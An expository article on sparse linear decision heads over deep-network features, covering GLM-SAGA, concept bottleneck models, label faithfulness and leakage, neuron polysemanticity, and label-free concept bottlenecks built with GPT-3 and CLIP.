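# Sparse Linear Heads on Deep Features and the Faithfulness of Feature Labels

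## What a sparse head on learned features shows, and what its labels add

A sparse linear head is a final layer for a neural network that computes each class score from only a few of the network's internal features. Researchers in interpretability, the part of machine learning concerned with explaining why models produce their outputs, fit such heads to make a classifier's decisions readable. Instead of thousands of numbers, a person sees a short weighted sum with a word, phrase or picture labeling each term. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but checking the labels requires images with a record of what they actually show, which most applications lack.

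### A class score as a sum

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, treat a deep network as a feature extractor followed by a linear decision layer. The extractor turns an input, say a photograph, into a list of numbers $z_1, \dots, z_d$, which are the features. The linear layer, or head, then gives each class $y$ the score

$$s_y = b_y + \sum_j w_{y,j}\, z_j$$

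where $b_y$ is a constant for the class (its bias) and $w_{y,j}$ is the weight that connects feature $j$ to the class. The class with the highest score becomes the prediction. Each product $w_{y,j} z_j$ is the contribution of one feature to one class on one input.

In an ordinary network, nearly every weight in the head is nonzero. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 features, so a full account of one class score has 2,048 terms. Wong and colleagues refit the head with the elastic net, a regression method whose penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, leaving few enough terms for a person to read.

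This invented example uses a head with three features and two classes. Somebody has labeled the features "red head", "long beak" and "water", and the second column shows their values for one photograph.

| Feature | Value | Weight, woodpecker | Contribution | Weight, heron | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red head" | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| "long beak" | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
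| "water" | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Bias | | | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| Score | | | **1.6** | | **1.1** |

The model predicts woodpecker, apparently because of the red head. If we rename the features "tree bark", "upright trunk" and "open sky" without changing any numbers, woodpecker still scores 1.6 and heron 1.1. But the explanation changes, because the model now seems to recognize woodpeckers by the tree they sit on, and a cautious user would expect it to fail on a woodpecker at a garden feeder. The formula for $s_y$ doesn't include the feature names, so we can't tell from the weights and scores which set of names is right.

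McDermott made this complaint about AI in 1976, in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, which criticized programs that seemed to understand things because their code used suggestive English names. The essay *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, quotes the remedy, which is to replace a name such as STATE-OF-MIND with a meaningless symbol such as G1073 and see whether the programmer still admires the system. Renaming the features of a sparse head in this way removes its explanation without changing its accuracy. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) makes the same distinction for linear models. One common sense of transparency requires each input to be individually meaningful, which rules out models built on anonymous features, however simple their arithmetic.

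### Exact sums, true labels and convincing stories

Three separate things can be right or wrong about the woodpecker explanation. The first is its arithmetic, which is right by construction: the contributions add up to the score that decided the prediction. This is an advantage over explanation methods that only approximate a model. But the guarantee covers only the network with the sparse head. The original network weighted the same features differently and may classify some photographs differently. The sum also doesn't explain how the extractor arrived at 0.9 for the first feature.

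Another question is whether the feature labeled "red head" is high when the bird has a red head and low when it does not. The answer depends on how the feature relates to actual birds, and the sum is no evidence either way.

The last is whether a person finds the explanation convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls this plausibility and contrasts it with faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Both sets of names in the example are plausible. A true label can also make an explanation seem less plausible. A birder may object that water is not part of a heron, but if the model relies on water, an explanation that includes it is accurate.

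Even when features are named correctly, the sign of a weight can depend on which other features are in the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, where the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Similarly, a negative weight on "water" means that water lowers the woodpecker score given the other features in this head, and the sign could change if different features were selected.

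### Names before features, or features before names

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 models that base their predictions on named concepts, most of them with a linear layer on top. It distinguishes choosing the concepts and their meanings from tying each concept to patterns in the data, and developers can do either first.

Wong and colleagues fit a sparse head to the features of an already trained network, and only then use separate tools to find out what the features it keeps respond to. One tool synthesizes an input that drives a feature as high as possible, and another finds the image patches or words that most affect its value. Features are also labeled after the head is fit when the head uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few units from a large learned dictionary. The label is a hypothesis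 about an existing feature. If it is wrong, the feature may respond to something else, or to several unrelated things.

The other approach starts with named concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one layer of a network to predict concepts that humans had annotated for every training image. For photographs of 200 bird species, for example, the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing color and beak shape. Every class prediction had to pass through the concept layer, so a user could overwrite a wrong concept score and see the prediction change.

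Annotation on this scale is expensive, but *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes how models that relate images to text removed the need for it. The most common choice is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text to convert a picture and a phrase into vectors in the same space. The closer the vectors' directions, the better the phrase fits the picture, so developers use this similarity in place of a human's judgment that, say, "long beak" applies.

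When developers choose the names first, a name does affect its feature during training. If the developer asks for "water", training pushes the feature toward whatever the human or machine annotator marks as water. After training, the renaming argument applies in full, because the head only multiplies and adds, and the word "water" only records what the developer asked for.

Even with human annotators, a concept score can measure something other than what its label names. The bird attributes were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority label for its species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having black wings. A network can therefore do well on "black wings" in training by recognizing a crow and predicting the attributes crows usually have. (Their second dataset, of knee x-rays, had separate annotations for each image and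 does not share the problem.) In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked at which pixels most affected the concept scores in bottlenecks trained on the same bird data. The "wing pattern" score depended on the entire bird, and the "leg color" score did not depend on the leg. They add that the tools for tracing a score back to pixels may be ill suited to concept bottlenecks, so these results give reason to doubt the labels but don't prove them wrong.

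### Label faithfulness and leakage

Label faithfulness is the degree to which a feature is active when, and only when, the thing its label names is present. The detection rate alone doesn't measure this, because a feature that fires on every photograph never misses a red head but is worthless for detecting one. Accuracy is misleading for rare concepts, since a feature that never fires is 98% accurate for something that appears in 2% of images. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, therefore score concepts by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random image with the concept gets a higher value than a random image without it.

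Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a formal version for models that keep a trained network fixed and learn a map from its activations to concept scores. They call the map faithful if it minimizes the expected error between its scores and the true concepts,

$$\arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(f(x)),\, c)\big]$$

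where $f(x)$ is the network's activation on image $x$, $\pi_\theta$ the map, $c$ the true concepts and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of error. The subscript on $P$ does a good deal of the work. The average runs over the images of the task itself, so a "water" detector that does well on landscape photographs may still fail the test on close-ups of birds. The definition also has a limit, because it picks out the best map on offer. If the activations hold hardly any trace of beak length, the best available "long beak" score is still a bad one.

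Information leakage is a different fault. A feature leaks when it carries information that the concept in its label does not contain. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes it in terms of mutual information $I$, which measures in bits how much one quantity tells about another. With $C_i$ for the true concept, $\hat{C}_i$ for the model's representation of it and $Y$ for the class, there is task leakage when

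$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

and inter-concept leakage when the representation of one concept tells more about a second concept than the true value of the first would.

A feature's label can be false even without leakage. Suppose half of a set of photographs show herons and half show woodpeckers, with water in 90% of the heron pictures and 10% of the woodpecker pictures. Knowing whether water is present then provides about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to tell the species apart. Suppose also that the feature labeled "water" actually responds to blue sky, which appears in 60% of the heron pictures and 40% of the woodpecker pictures and is otherwise unrelated to their content. That feature provides about 0.03 bits. This is less information about the species than its label implies, so nothing has leaked, but the feature and its label disagree on 42% of the photographs. A head may still give the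 feature a small weight, and a reader will then wrongly attribute its effect to water. Schmalwasser and colleagues likewise stress that the failures they study persist without leakage.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage under correct labels in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and every five, and balanced odd digits against even ones. One network learned to output two probabilities, that the digit is a four and that it is a five. The right answer to both is always "no", so a network can get every concept right. A second network then had to tell odd from even using only those two probabilities. Because the true concepts never vary, using them alone would give 50% accuracy at best, but the second network reached 69%.

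The information came from how strongly the model rejected a concept. The probability that an image is a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, and that distance varies with the general shape of the digit. The "is 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the images, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The scores leaked even though Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concepts first, with no reference to odd or even. Margeloiu and colleagues had attributed leakage to training the concepts and the classes together. Mahinpei and colleagues used a small neural network for the second stage, so the 69% figure shows how much information the scores contain, not how much a sparse linear head would extract.

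A large contribution in the head no longer shows that the named concept matters. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model whose score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, which does not show that tremors and Parkinson's go together in the data. The usual measures can miss this problem. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that have similar concept and task scores but different amounts of leakage.

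Espinosa Zarlenga disputes that leakage is always a defect. He argues that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and that a model whose list lacks "scales" cannot reliably identify reptiles unless the information gets through some other way. A leaky model can therefore be more accurate, and with suitable training it still responds properly when a user corrects its concepts. He adds that an incomplete model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. This is a good argument about accuracy and correction, but it is less help to someone reading the sum, because in a leaky model the information about "scales" may be included in the contribution of "green", where no reader would look for it.

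Researchers may rarely check whether the labels are accurate. Debole and colleagues complain that most work on bottlenecks supervised by image-text models concentrates on the accuracy of the final prediction. Knab and colleagues found no standard procedure for testing whether concept scores track their concepts. They also found few user studies, and those often ask only whether the names mean something to people, a test that both "red head" and "tree bark" would pass. Sparse heads produce short, exact sums, but how much of their interpretability depends on unverified labels remains an open question.

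## Sparse decision layers on ResNet-50 and BERT

Wong and colleagues designed sparse heads for debugging, by which they meant finding model behavior that the developers had not expected. They tested the heads on ResNet-50, trained on either ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes) or Places-10 (a small collection of scenes such as ski slopes and laundromats). They also tested them on BERT, a language model that they used to classify film reviews by sentiment and Wikipedia comments by toxicity.

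### Fitting the head

The elastic net is easiest to write for a model with one numerical output. It looks for the weights $\beta$ and the constant $\beta_0$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2N}\lVert X\beta + \beta_0 - y\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\Big(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\Big)$$

Each row of $X$ holds the features of one of the $N$ training examples, with each feature standardized to mean zero and variance one, and $y$ holds the correct outputs. The first term is the prediction error and the second is the penalty. For classification, a logistic loss replaces the squared error and the penalty stays the same.

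The penalty combines two parts in proportions set by $\alpha$. The sum of absolute weights, $\lVert\beta\rVert_1$, pulls every weight toward zero with the same force regardless of its size, so a feature that reduces the error too little gets a weight of exactly zero. The sum of squared weights pulls less as a weight shrinks, so it never removes a feature by itself, but it makes strongly correlated features enter the model together. Without it, the fit could keep one of two near-identical features and drop the other almost by chance, and a reader would take the choice as meaningful.

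The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the whole penalty. If it is high enough, every weight is zero and the head predicts from its constant alone. Wong and colleagues start there and lower $\lambda$ in 100 steps to a thousandth of its first value, starting each fit from the previous solution. This series of heads, from empty to nearly dense, is called the regularization path.

Existing software could not compute such a path at ImageNet's size. The standard program, glmnet, adjusts one weight at a time, which is hard to spread across a graphics card's many processors. Wong and colleagues wrote GLM-SAGA, which updates all the weights together from small batches of examples. These updates are noisy, so the program stores each training example's latest gradient (the direction in which the error changes fastest) and uses the stored gradients to correct each step. Full gradients for a million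 images would not fit in memory, but for a linear model the program needs to store only one number per class for each image.

On 50,000 images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, glmnet took nearly 13 hours on a six-core processor, while GLM-SAGA took 33 minutes on a graphics card. With 1,000 images, glmnet was faster. GLM-SAGA took about six hours to compute the full ImageNet path.

To pick one head from the path, Wong and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data and took the sparsest head whose accuracy on that data was within 5% of the best. They describe this threshold as illustrative. Test accuracy fell by less than two points for the ImageNet head and by almost six for the Places-10 head.

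### Short lists from a dense layer

A developer could skip the refitting and read off the largest weights of the original, dense layer. Lenders do something similar when they give the principal reasons for a credit decision. To test such short lists of features, Wong and colleagues measured accuracy using only the features with the largest weights (10 for images, 5 for text), then using only the remaining features.

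| Accuracy, % | Dense, all | Dense, largest | Dense, rest | Sparse, all | Sparse, largest | Sparse, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| Places-10 | 83.30 | 83.60 | 81.20 | 77.40 | 77.40 | 10.00 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 91.51 | 53.10 | 91.28 | 90.37 | 90.37 | 50.92 |
| Toxic comments | 83.33 | 55.35 | 57.87 | 82.47 | 82.33 | 50.00 |

The film reviews are the clearest case. With only its five largest weights, the dense layer classifies 53.10% of them correctly, barely better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. With every feature except those five, it reaches 91.28%. An explanation of the model based on its top five features would therefore describe features that can be removed with little loss of accuracy. The sparse head scores 90.37% whether it uses only its five largest weights or all of them.

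Each entry in a truncated explanation of a dense layer can therefore be correct while the whole list accounts for almost none of the model's accuracy. On Places-10, by contrast, the ten largest dense weights do as well as the full layer, but the remaining features do nearly as well without them, so those ten are one adequate list among several. Sparse heads can also use too many features to truncate without losing accuracy. Wong and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 adversarially, on images altered to fool it, and cutting its sparse head to ten features lowered accuracy from 59.99% to 45.82%.

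The table's results don't depend on labels, so they support reading a sparse head's short list of terms but not any particular interpretation of those terms.

### Predicting the model from pictures

Wong and colleagues next asked whether people understand a model better through its sparse head. They recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them five of the features that the head used for an ImageNet class, without naming the class. Each feature appeared as a synthetic image of what activates it, with a rescaled weight. The annotators then chose which of three photographs best matched the synthetic images. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for the hidden class, regardless of what the photograph actually showed.

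There were 1,000 tasks for each kind of head, covering 100 classes. Annotators picked the right photograph 63.0% of the time with the sparse head and 35.6% with the dense head, where chance is 33.3%. The sparse head's advantage held even when the right photograph belonged to another class (57.3% against 30.6%), which suggests that annotators were following the model and not just recognizing an object.

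Part of the gap may come from how fully the features were sampled. The researchers drew the five features at random from those with more than 5% of the largest weight. Five is a fair sample of the about 39 features per class that this sparse head used, but a much smaller share of the dense layer's 2,048. The study can't separate the effect of a fuller sample from any effect of the sparse head's features being easier to understand.

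It also provides little evidence about names, because annotators saw pictures and weights but never words. Their success supports the claim that the pictures carry information about what the features respond to, enough to rank three photographs. It doesn't show whether two people would give a picture the same name, or whether that name would be faithful to the feature. Someone can match a feathery texture to a photograph without deciding whether it is a feather, a fern or fur.

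Wong and colleagues ran the study on the adversarially trained network because synthetic pictures for ordinary networks are often hard to make out, so the pictures in the study were also better than usual. The dense version of that network is almost 13 points less accurate on ImageNet than the standard one, so a developer who prefers the more accurate model gets worse pictures.

### The toxicity audit

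For text, Wong and colleagues labeled each feature with a word cloud. They used LIME, a method that estimates how much each word in a sentence raises or lowers an output. They applied it to individual features instead of class scores, averaged each word's effect over all the validation sentences that contained it, and put the 30 words with the strongest average effects in the cloud.

They used these clouds to audit two BERT models that detect toxic comments. Earlier researchers had found that the first, Toxic-BERT, treated mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity, but they had to collect labels for each group to measure this. With a sparse head, the problem was visible in the clouds. Words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the words for features that detect toxicity, compared with 7.5% in the clouds for the dense layer's ten largest weights.

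The second model, Debiased-BERT, was an attempt to remove this bias. Identity words no longer appeared as evidence for toxicity, but they made up 43% of the clouds for features that detect non-toxic comments. This suggested that mentioning an identity group now made the model more likely to classify a comment as non-toxic.

Wong and colleagues tested the guess by adding an identity word to the end of toxic comments that the sparse model had classified correctly. Adding "christianity" to one comment lowered its toxicity score from 0.52 to 0.49, just below the 0.5 threshold for toxicity. The same word flipped the classification of 74.4% of the comments. It also flipped 62.2% of them in the model with its original dense layer, so the sparse head had not introduced the bias.

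This is a good way to use an unverified label. The word cloud led to an experiment that could have failed, and the result holds even if the cloud was partly wrong. But the result confirms a claim about the model, not the label of any one feature, since the added word may have acted through several features at once. The effect may also be smaller than 74.4% implies, because the three examples in the paper all start at 0.51 or 0.52, where a small shift is enough to change the prediction. A stricter test would compare "christianity" with a neutral word added to the same comments.

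For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues showed annotators the three photographs from each of two classes that most activated a feature. They asked the annotators to describe, in their own words, any pattern the six had in common and to say whether it belonged to the objects or their surroundings. Annotators found a common pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse head than with the dense one. A description based on six extreme photographs may miss what the feature does on others. The researchers edited some inputs here too. Annotators had linked "water" to the class "snorkel", and pasting water into photographs of other things made the model predict a snorkel. Wong and colleagues report that such edits worked consistently, but they show only selected images and give no success rate.

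### Counterfactuals and misclassified images

Wong and colleagues also used sparse heads to generate counterfactuals, which are small changes to an input that reverse the prediction. In a film review classified as positive, they replaced a word from the word cloud of a feature supporting that prediction with a random word from the opposite side of the same cloud. "Something likable about the marquis" became "something irritating about the marquis", and the sentiment score fell from 0.73 to 0.34. Such swaps reversed the sparse head's prediction 73.1% of the time and the dense head's 52.2%.

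This is a weak test of labels, because any competent sentiment classifier should react when "irritating" replaces "likable", whichever feature the substitution was based on. The gap between the heads is more informative, because it suggests that the features a sparse head keeps have more influence on its predictions.

The last debugging task was to trace errors. When the model predicts class $p$ and the true class is $l$, a feature's share in the mistake is the difference between its two contributions,

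$$\gamma_i = w_{p,i}\, z_i - w_{l,i}\, z_i$$

In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, setting the feature with the highest $\gamma_i$ to zero corrected 26% of all errors, or 5,673 images. (Elsewhere in the paper the figure is "over 30%".) Annotators then saw some of these images, without class names, next to the synthetic picture of the responsible feature. They judged that the picture matched the image in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. In one such error, the model seems to have associated red tips too closely with maracas, so Wong and colleagues suggest adding training photographs of maracas without red tips.

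This is better evidence about the picture labels than the prediction study, because these are ordinary images on which the feature caused a mistake. But it only tests whether the pattern is present when the feature is high. Nobody checked how often the pattern appears when the feature is low.

### Whether a neuron has one meaning

A word cloud or synthetic picture is most useful if the feature stands for one thing, and many researchers have doubted that single neurons do. The best-known counterexample is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition, in which a network that has more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*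 makes a related case for AlexNet, another early classifier, where the main directions of variation across all neurons gave more complete and understandable explanations than individual neurons did.

Cammarata argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata helped find some of the original examples and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons expanding from one feature to related ones. For example, one neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

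A sparse head reads a network's last layer, so the essay's results for the last layer of InceptionV1 are the most relevant here. Almost none of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original network, but 99–100% were after Cammarata retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and data. If this holds for other classifiers, the difficulty of naming features depends a good deal on which network the developer starts from. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on where one draws the line between one function and two, and on how far one looks into weak activations.

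Two more studies followed in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger Qwen model and found that most neurons have a single role or one that far outweighs the others, though some are truly polysemantic. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison because it rarely contains passages on closely related topics. The description "Colorado" could pass this test even if the neuron responds to every state in the Rocky Mountains.

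Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, 2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron fires does not mention John.

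The "John" neuron has one function, but the inputs that activate it have nothing else in common. A shared function is less helpful for labeling a sparse head's features than a shared input pattern would be, because the head's weights already give each feature's exact effect on every class. A label has to describe what in the input makes the feature high, and the "John" neuron might need two labels.

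Other work in 2026 compared how many neurons models need, rather than what the neurons mean. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the units of sparse autoencoders. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata and Tigges, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A full explanation may therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron has a clear name.

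The head gives each neuron a single signed weight per class, so it can't weight the neuron's two poles separately. Suppose that a neuron is positive for snow and negative for harbors, and that its weight for "ski slope" is 2. A value of 0.8 contributes +1.6, and a value of −0.5 contributes −1.0. A reader who knows only the label "snow" will take the −1.0 to mean that snow is missing, when the model has detected a harbor. The head also can't count both snow and harbors as evidence for the same class, which might be useful for "Norwegian town". One remedy is to split the neuron into two inputs, $\max(z,0)$ and $\max(-z,0)$, each with its own label and weight, though this can double the number of terms.

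How much this matters depends on the network. ResNet-50's final features are averages of non-negative numbers, so they become negative only when the elastic net rescales them, and a negative value then means "less than average". BERT's features can take either sign, and Wong and colleagues drew separate word clouds for positive and negative values. In the sentiment example the two clouds had opposite meanings, with "marvel" in one and "failure" in the other, so one name could describe the whole axis. The 2026 language-model studies examined neurons inside the network, not the features that reach a classifier's head, so their percentages may not apply to those features.

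### Later sparse heads and their labels

Wong and colleagues kept the features fixed, which limits how sparse the head can be. With at most five features per class, GLM-SAGA reaches only 58.0% accuracy on ImageNet. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) avoided this limit with the SLDD-Model (sparse low-dimensional decision model). They selected 50 of ResNet-50's 2,048 features, fit a head that uses five per class on average, and then retrained the rest of the network with the head frozen. Retraining raised ImageNet accuracy from 44.8% to 72.8%, compared with 76.1% for the dense original. But the retrained network is a new model, so its head can't be used to debug the original.

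Norrenbrock and colleagues labeled the SLDD-Model's features after retraining. On bird photographs with human-annotated attributes, they compared each feature's average value on images with and without each attribute. Some features matched a color or a needle-shaped bill, while others matched no attribute. They had no annotations for aircraft, so they inspected features by hand and concluded that one responded to planes with four engines.

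Their next design, *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023), allows only three relations between a feature and a class: for, against or neutral. It also names features automatically, using the image-text model CLIP. CLIP scores how well each attribute on a list fits each training image, and each feature receives the attribute whose scores most closely follow the feature's values. Norrenbrock and colleagues ranked the attributes by agreement with human annotations of the birds. CLIP's choice ranked 43rd on average, compared with about 156th for a random choice, so the method clearly works better than chance, but a typical first choice is far from the best available name. It did much better when choosing among attributes of one type, such as wing colors, and when CLIP's match was strong. Weak matches may come from features that correspond to nothing on the list.

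*Q-SENN* also compares the designs on the bird photographs. In the table, "alignment" measures how strongly a feature's value changes with its best-matching attribute, and "dependence" is the largest contribution's average share of the total absolute contributions to the class score.

| Head | Accuracy, % | Alignment | Dependence, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 86.7 | 1.0 | 10.4 |
| GLM-SAGA, at most 5 per class | 77.7 | 1.0 | 49.2 |
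| SLDD-Model | 85.7 | 1.9 | 46.9 |
| Q-SENN | 85.9 | 2.2 | 30.0 |
| Q-SENN without the three-valued weights | 85.4 | 3.1 | 46.8 |

The simpler weights came with lower alignment, 2.2 instead of 3.1, so a head that is easier to read can have features that are harder to name. High dependence is also a warning sign, because it can mean that a feature detects a whole class. With a newer set of ResNet-50 weights, GLM-SAGA reached 66% on ImageNet using 1.1 features per class. The only accurate label for a class detector is the name of the class, so an explanation like "it is a heron because the heron feature is high" is circular. Norrenbrock and colleagues add that measuring how interpretable their heads are requires experiments with people.

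*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser et al., 2025) simplifies the head further. Every weight is 0 or 1, every class has the same number of features, usually five, and there is no bias term, so a class score is the sum of its feature values. An optimizer selects the features and assigns them to classes in one step. It favors features that correlate with their classes, differ from one another and respond to a small region of the image, and it gives no two classes the same set. Retraining then adapts the features to their assigned classes. Because no weight is negative, the model can't use a feature as evidence against a class, which removes one source of misreading.

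The QPM's features have no built-in names. Norrenbrock and colleagues report that their model separates Rottweilers from Dobermans only by the head. The model shows exactly which features differ between the two breeds, but "head" is a human description of where a feature responds, and they leave more systematic naming to other tools. *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the same kind of decision layer to a general-purpose vision model.

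With 50 features for 200 bird species and five per species, each QPM feature is used for 20 species on average, and it may not correspond to one thing that they all share. Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, report that QPM features were polysemantic in every architecture they tested. To make this easy to see, they trained models on a mixture of birds and cars, and found features that were used for both. This seems to conflict with Cammarata's claim that a network with limited capacity learns broader concepts instead of mixing unrelated ones. However, the cases differ because a QPM fixes which classes share a feature before the final training, which then has to fit the feature to those classes.

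MonoQPM splits each feature after training. It groups the images that activate a feature by which of the network's internal units are active, and treats each group as a separate concept with its own classes. On the mixed data, this separated birds from cars perfectly without any labels, and it also reduced false activations. When the models output sets of candidate classes guaranteed to contain the right one 88% of the time, MonoQPM's sets on ImageNet were 66% as large as the QPM's. Norrenbrock and colleagues illustrate each concept with a representative photograph, so a person still has to name it.

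## The label-free concept bottleneck, where names are chosen before features

MonoQPM and the designs before it train the features first and leave a person or another tool to name them. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) instead started with a list of phrases such as "a red head", trained one feature to match each phrase, and then fit a sparse head on those features. Koh and colleagues had needed human annotations of every concept, but the label-free version uses two OpenAI models instead. The language model GPT-3 writes the phrases, and CLIP scores how well each phrase fits each training image. The images still have class labels, so "label-free" refers only to the missing human annotations of concepts.

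### Writing and filtering the concepts

For each class, Oikarinen and colleagues used three separate prompts to ask GPT-3 for the most important features for recognizing the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses, or broader categories. They included two worked examples in each prompt, ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers. For "scuba diver", GPT-3 answered the first prompt with phrases such as "a wet suit", "flippers" and "a diving tank". Because answers to the second prompt describe surroundings, the finished head can recognize an object partly by what usually appears near it.

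Five filters then shorten the list. The last column of the table shows what they removed from the 177 phrases for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs in ten classes.

| Filter | Removes a concept if | Removed for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | 3, including "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" |
| Class names | its text similarity to a class name is above 0.85 | 10, including "a cat" and "vehicle" |
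| Duplicates | its text similarity to another concept on the list is above 0.9 | 10, including "4 wheels", which duplicates "four wheels" |
| Presence | its five highest CLIP scores on the training images average less than a cutoff (0.25 to 0.28, depending on the dataset) | 7, including "legs" and "passengers" |
| Projection | its trained feature has a similarity to CLIP's scores below 0.45 | 5, including "a coffee mug" and "a wheel" |

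CIFAR-10 contains horses, deer, cars and trucks, so its photographs show legs and wheels. The filters removed "legs" and "a wheel" because of how CLIP scored them, and Oikarinen and colleagues note that CLIP's scores tend to be low on such small images. The filters kept 142 other concepts, so losing a good one does little harm.

Keeping a bad concept is worse than discarding a good one, because the bad concept can appear in an explanation. Debole and colleagues found "a loud, harsh cry" and "a Mohs hardness of 10", a measure used for minerals, in the filtered list for the bird photographs. One of the original paper's diagrams includes "good acoustics" among the concepts that the head uses to classify photographs of places. No photograph can show a cry or good acoustics, but CLIP gives every phrase a score on every image, and a feature can learn to reproduce those scores.

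### Matching features to CLIP's scores

The next step turns each phrase into a feature. Oikarinen and colleagues keep a trained network (the backbone) fixed and learn a matrix $W_c$ that converts its activations $f(x)$ into concept scores $W_c f(x)$. The targets come from a table $P$ with one row per training image and one column per phrase,

$$P_{i,j} = E_I(x_i)\cdot E_T(t_j)$$

where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's encoders for images and text. Column $j$ therefore lists how well phrase $t_j$ fits each image according to CLIP. Let $q_j$ be the list of feature $j$'s values on the same images. After standardizing both lists to mean zero and standard deviation one, shown by the bars, training maximizes their similarity:

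$$\text{sim}(t_j, q_j) = \frac{\bar q_j^{\,3}\cdot \bar P_{:,j}^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_j^{\,3}\rVert_2\,\lVert \bar P_{:,j}^{\,3}\rVert_2}$$

The cube applies to each entry of a list separately. Without it, the formula would be the ordinary correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues call their version "cos cubed" and use the cube to give more influence to images with high scores. An image that is one standard deviation above average on both lists adds 1 to the numerator with or without the cube, while an image that is three standard deviations above average on both adds 9 without it and 729 with it. Squaring would also emphasize extreme values, but it would erase the difference between high and low scores. Since most concepts are missing from most images, the few images with high scores are the most likely to contain the concept.

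The drawback of cos cubed similarity is that agreement on images without extreme values hardly counts. In an invented set of 1,000 images, suppose the feature and CLIP's score are both four standard deviations above average on ten images and vary independently, in bell curves, on the other 990. Their ordinary correlation is about 0.16, but their cos cubed similarity is about 0.82, far above the 0.45 needed to pass the last filter. The head multiplies its weights by the plain feature values, not their cubes, so the 990 unrelated values would still affect its predictions.

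Cos cubed adapts a method for naming neurons in existing networks, introduced in *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022). Like the naming step in Q-SENN, CLIP-Dissect picks the name whose CLIP scores best match the neuron's activations, but it can choose from a list as broad as the 20,000 most common English words. Oikarinen and Weng prefer a measure of the match that uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most.

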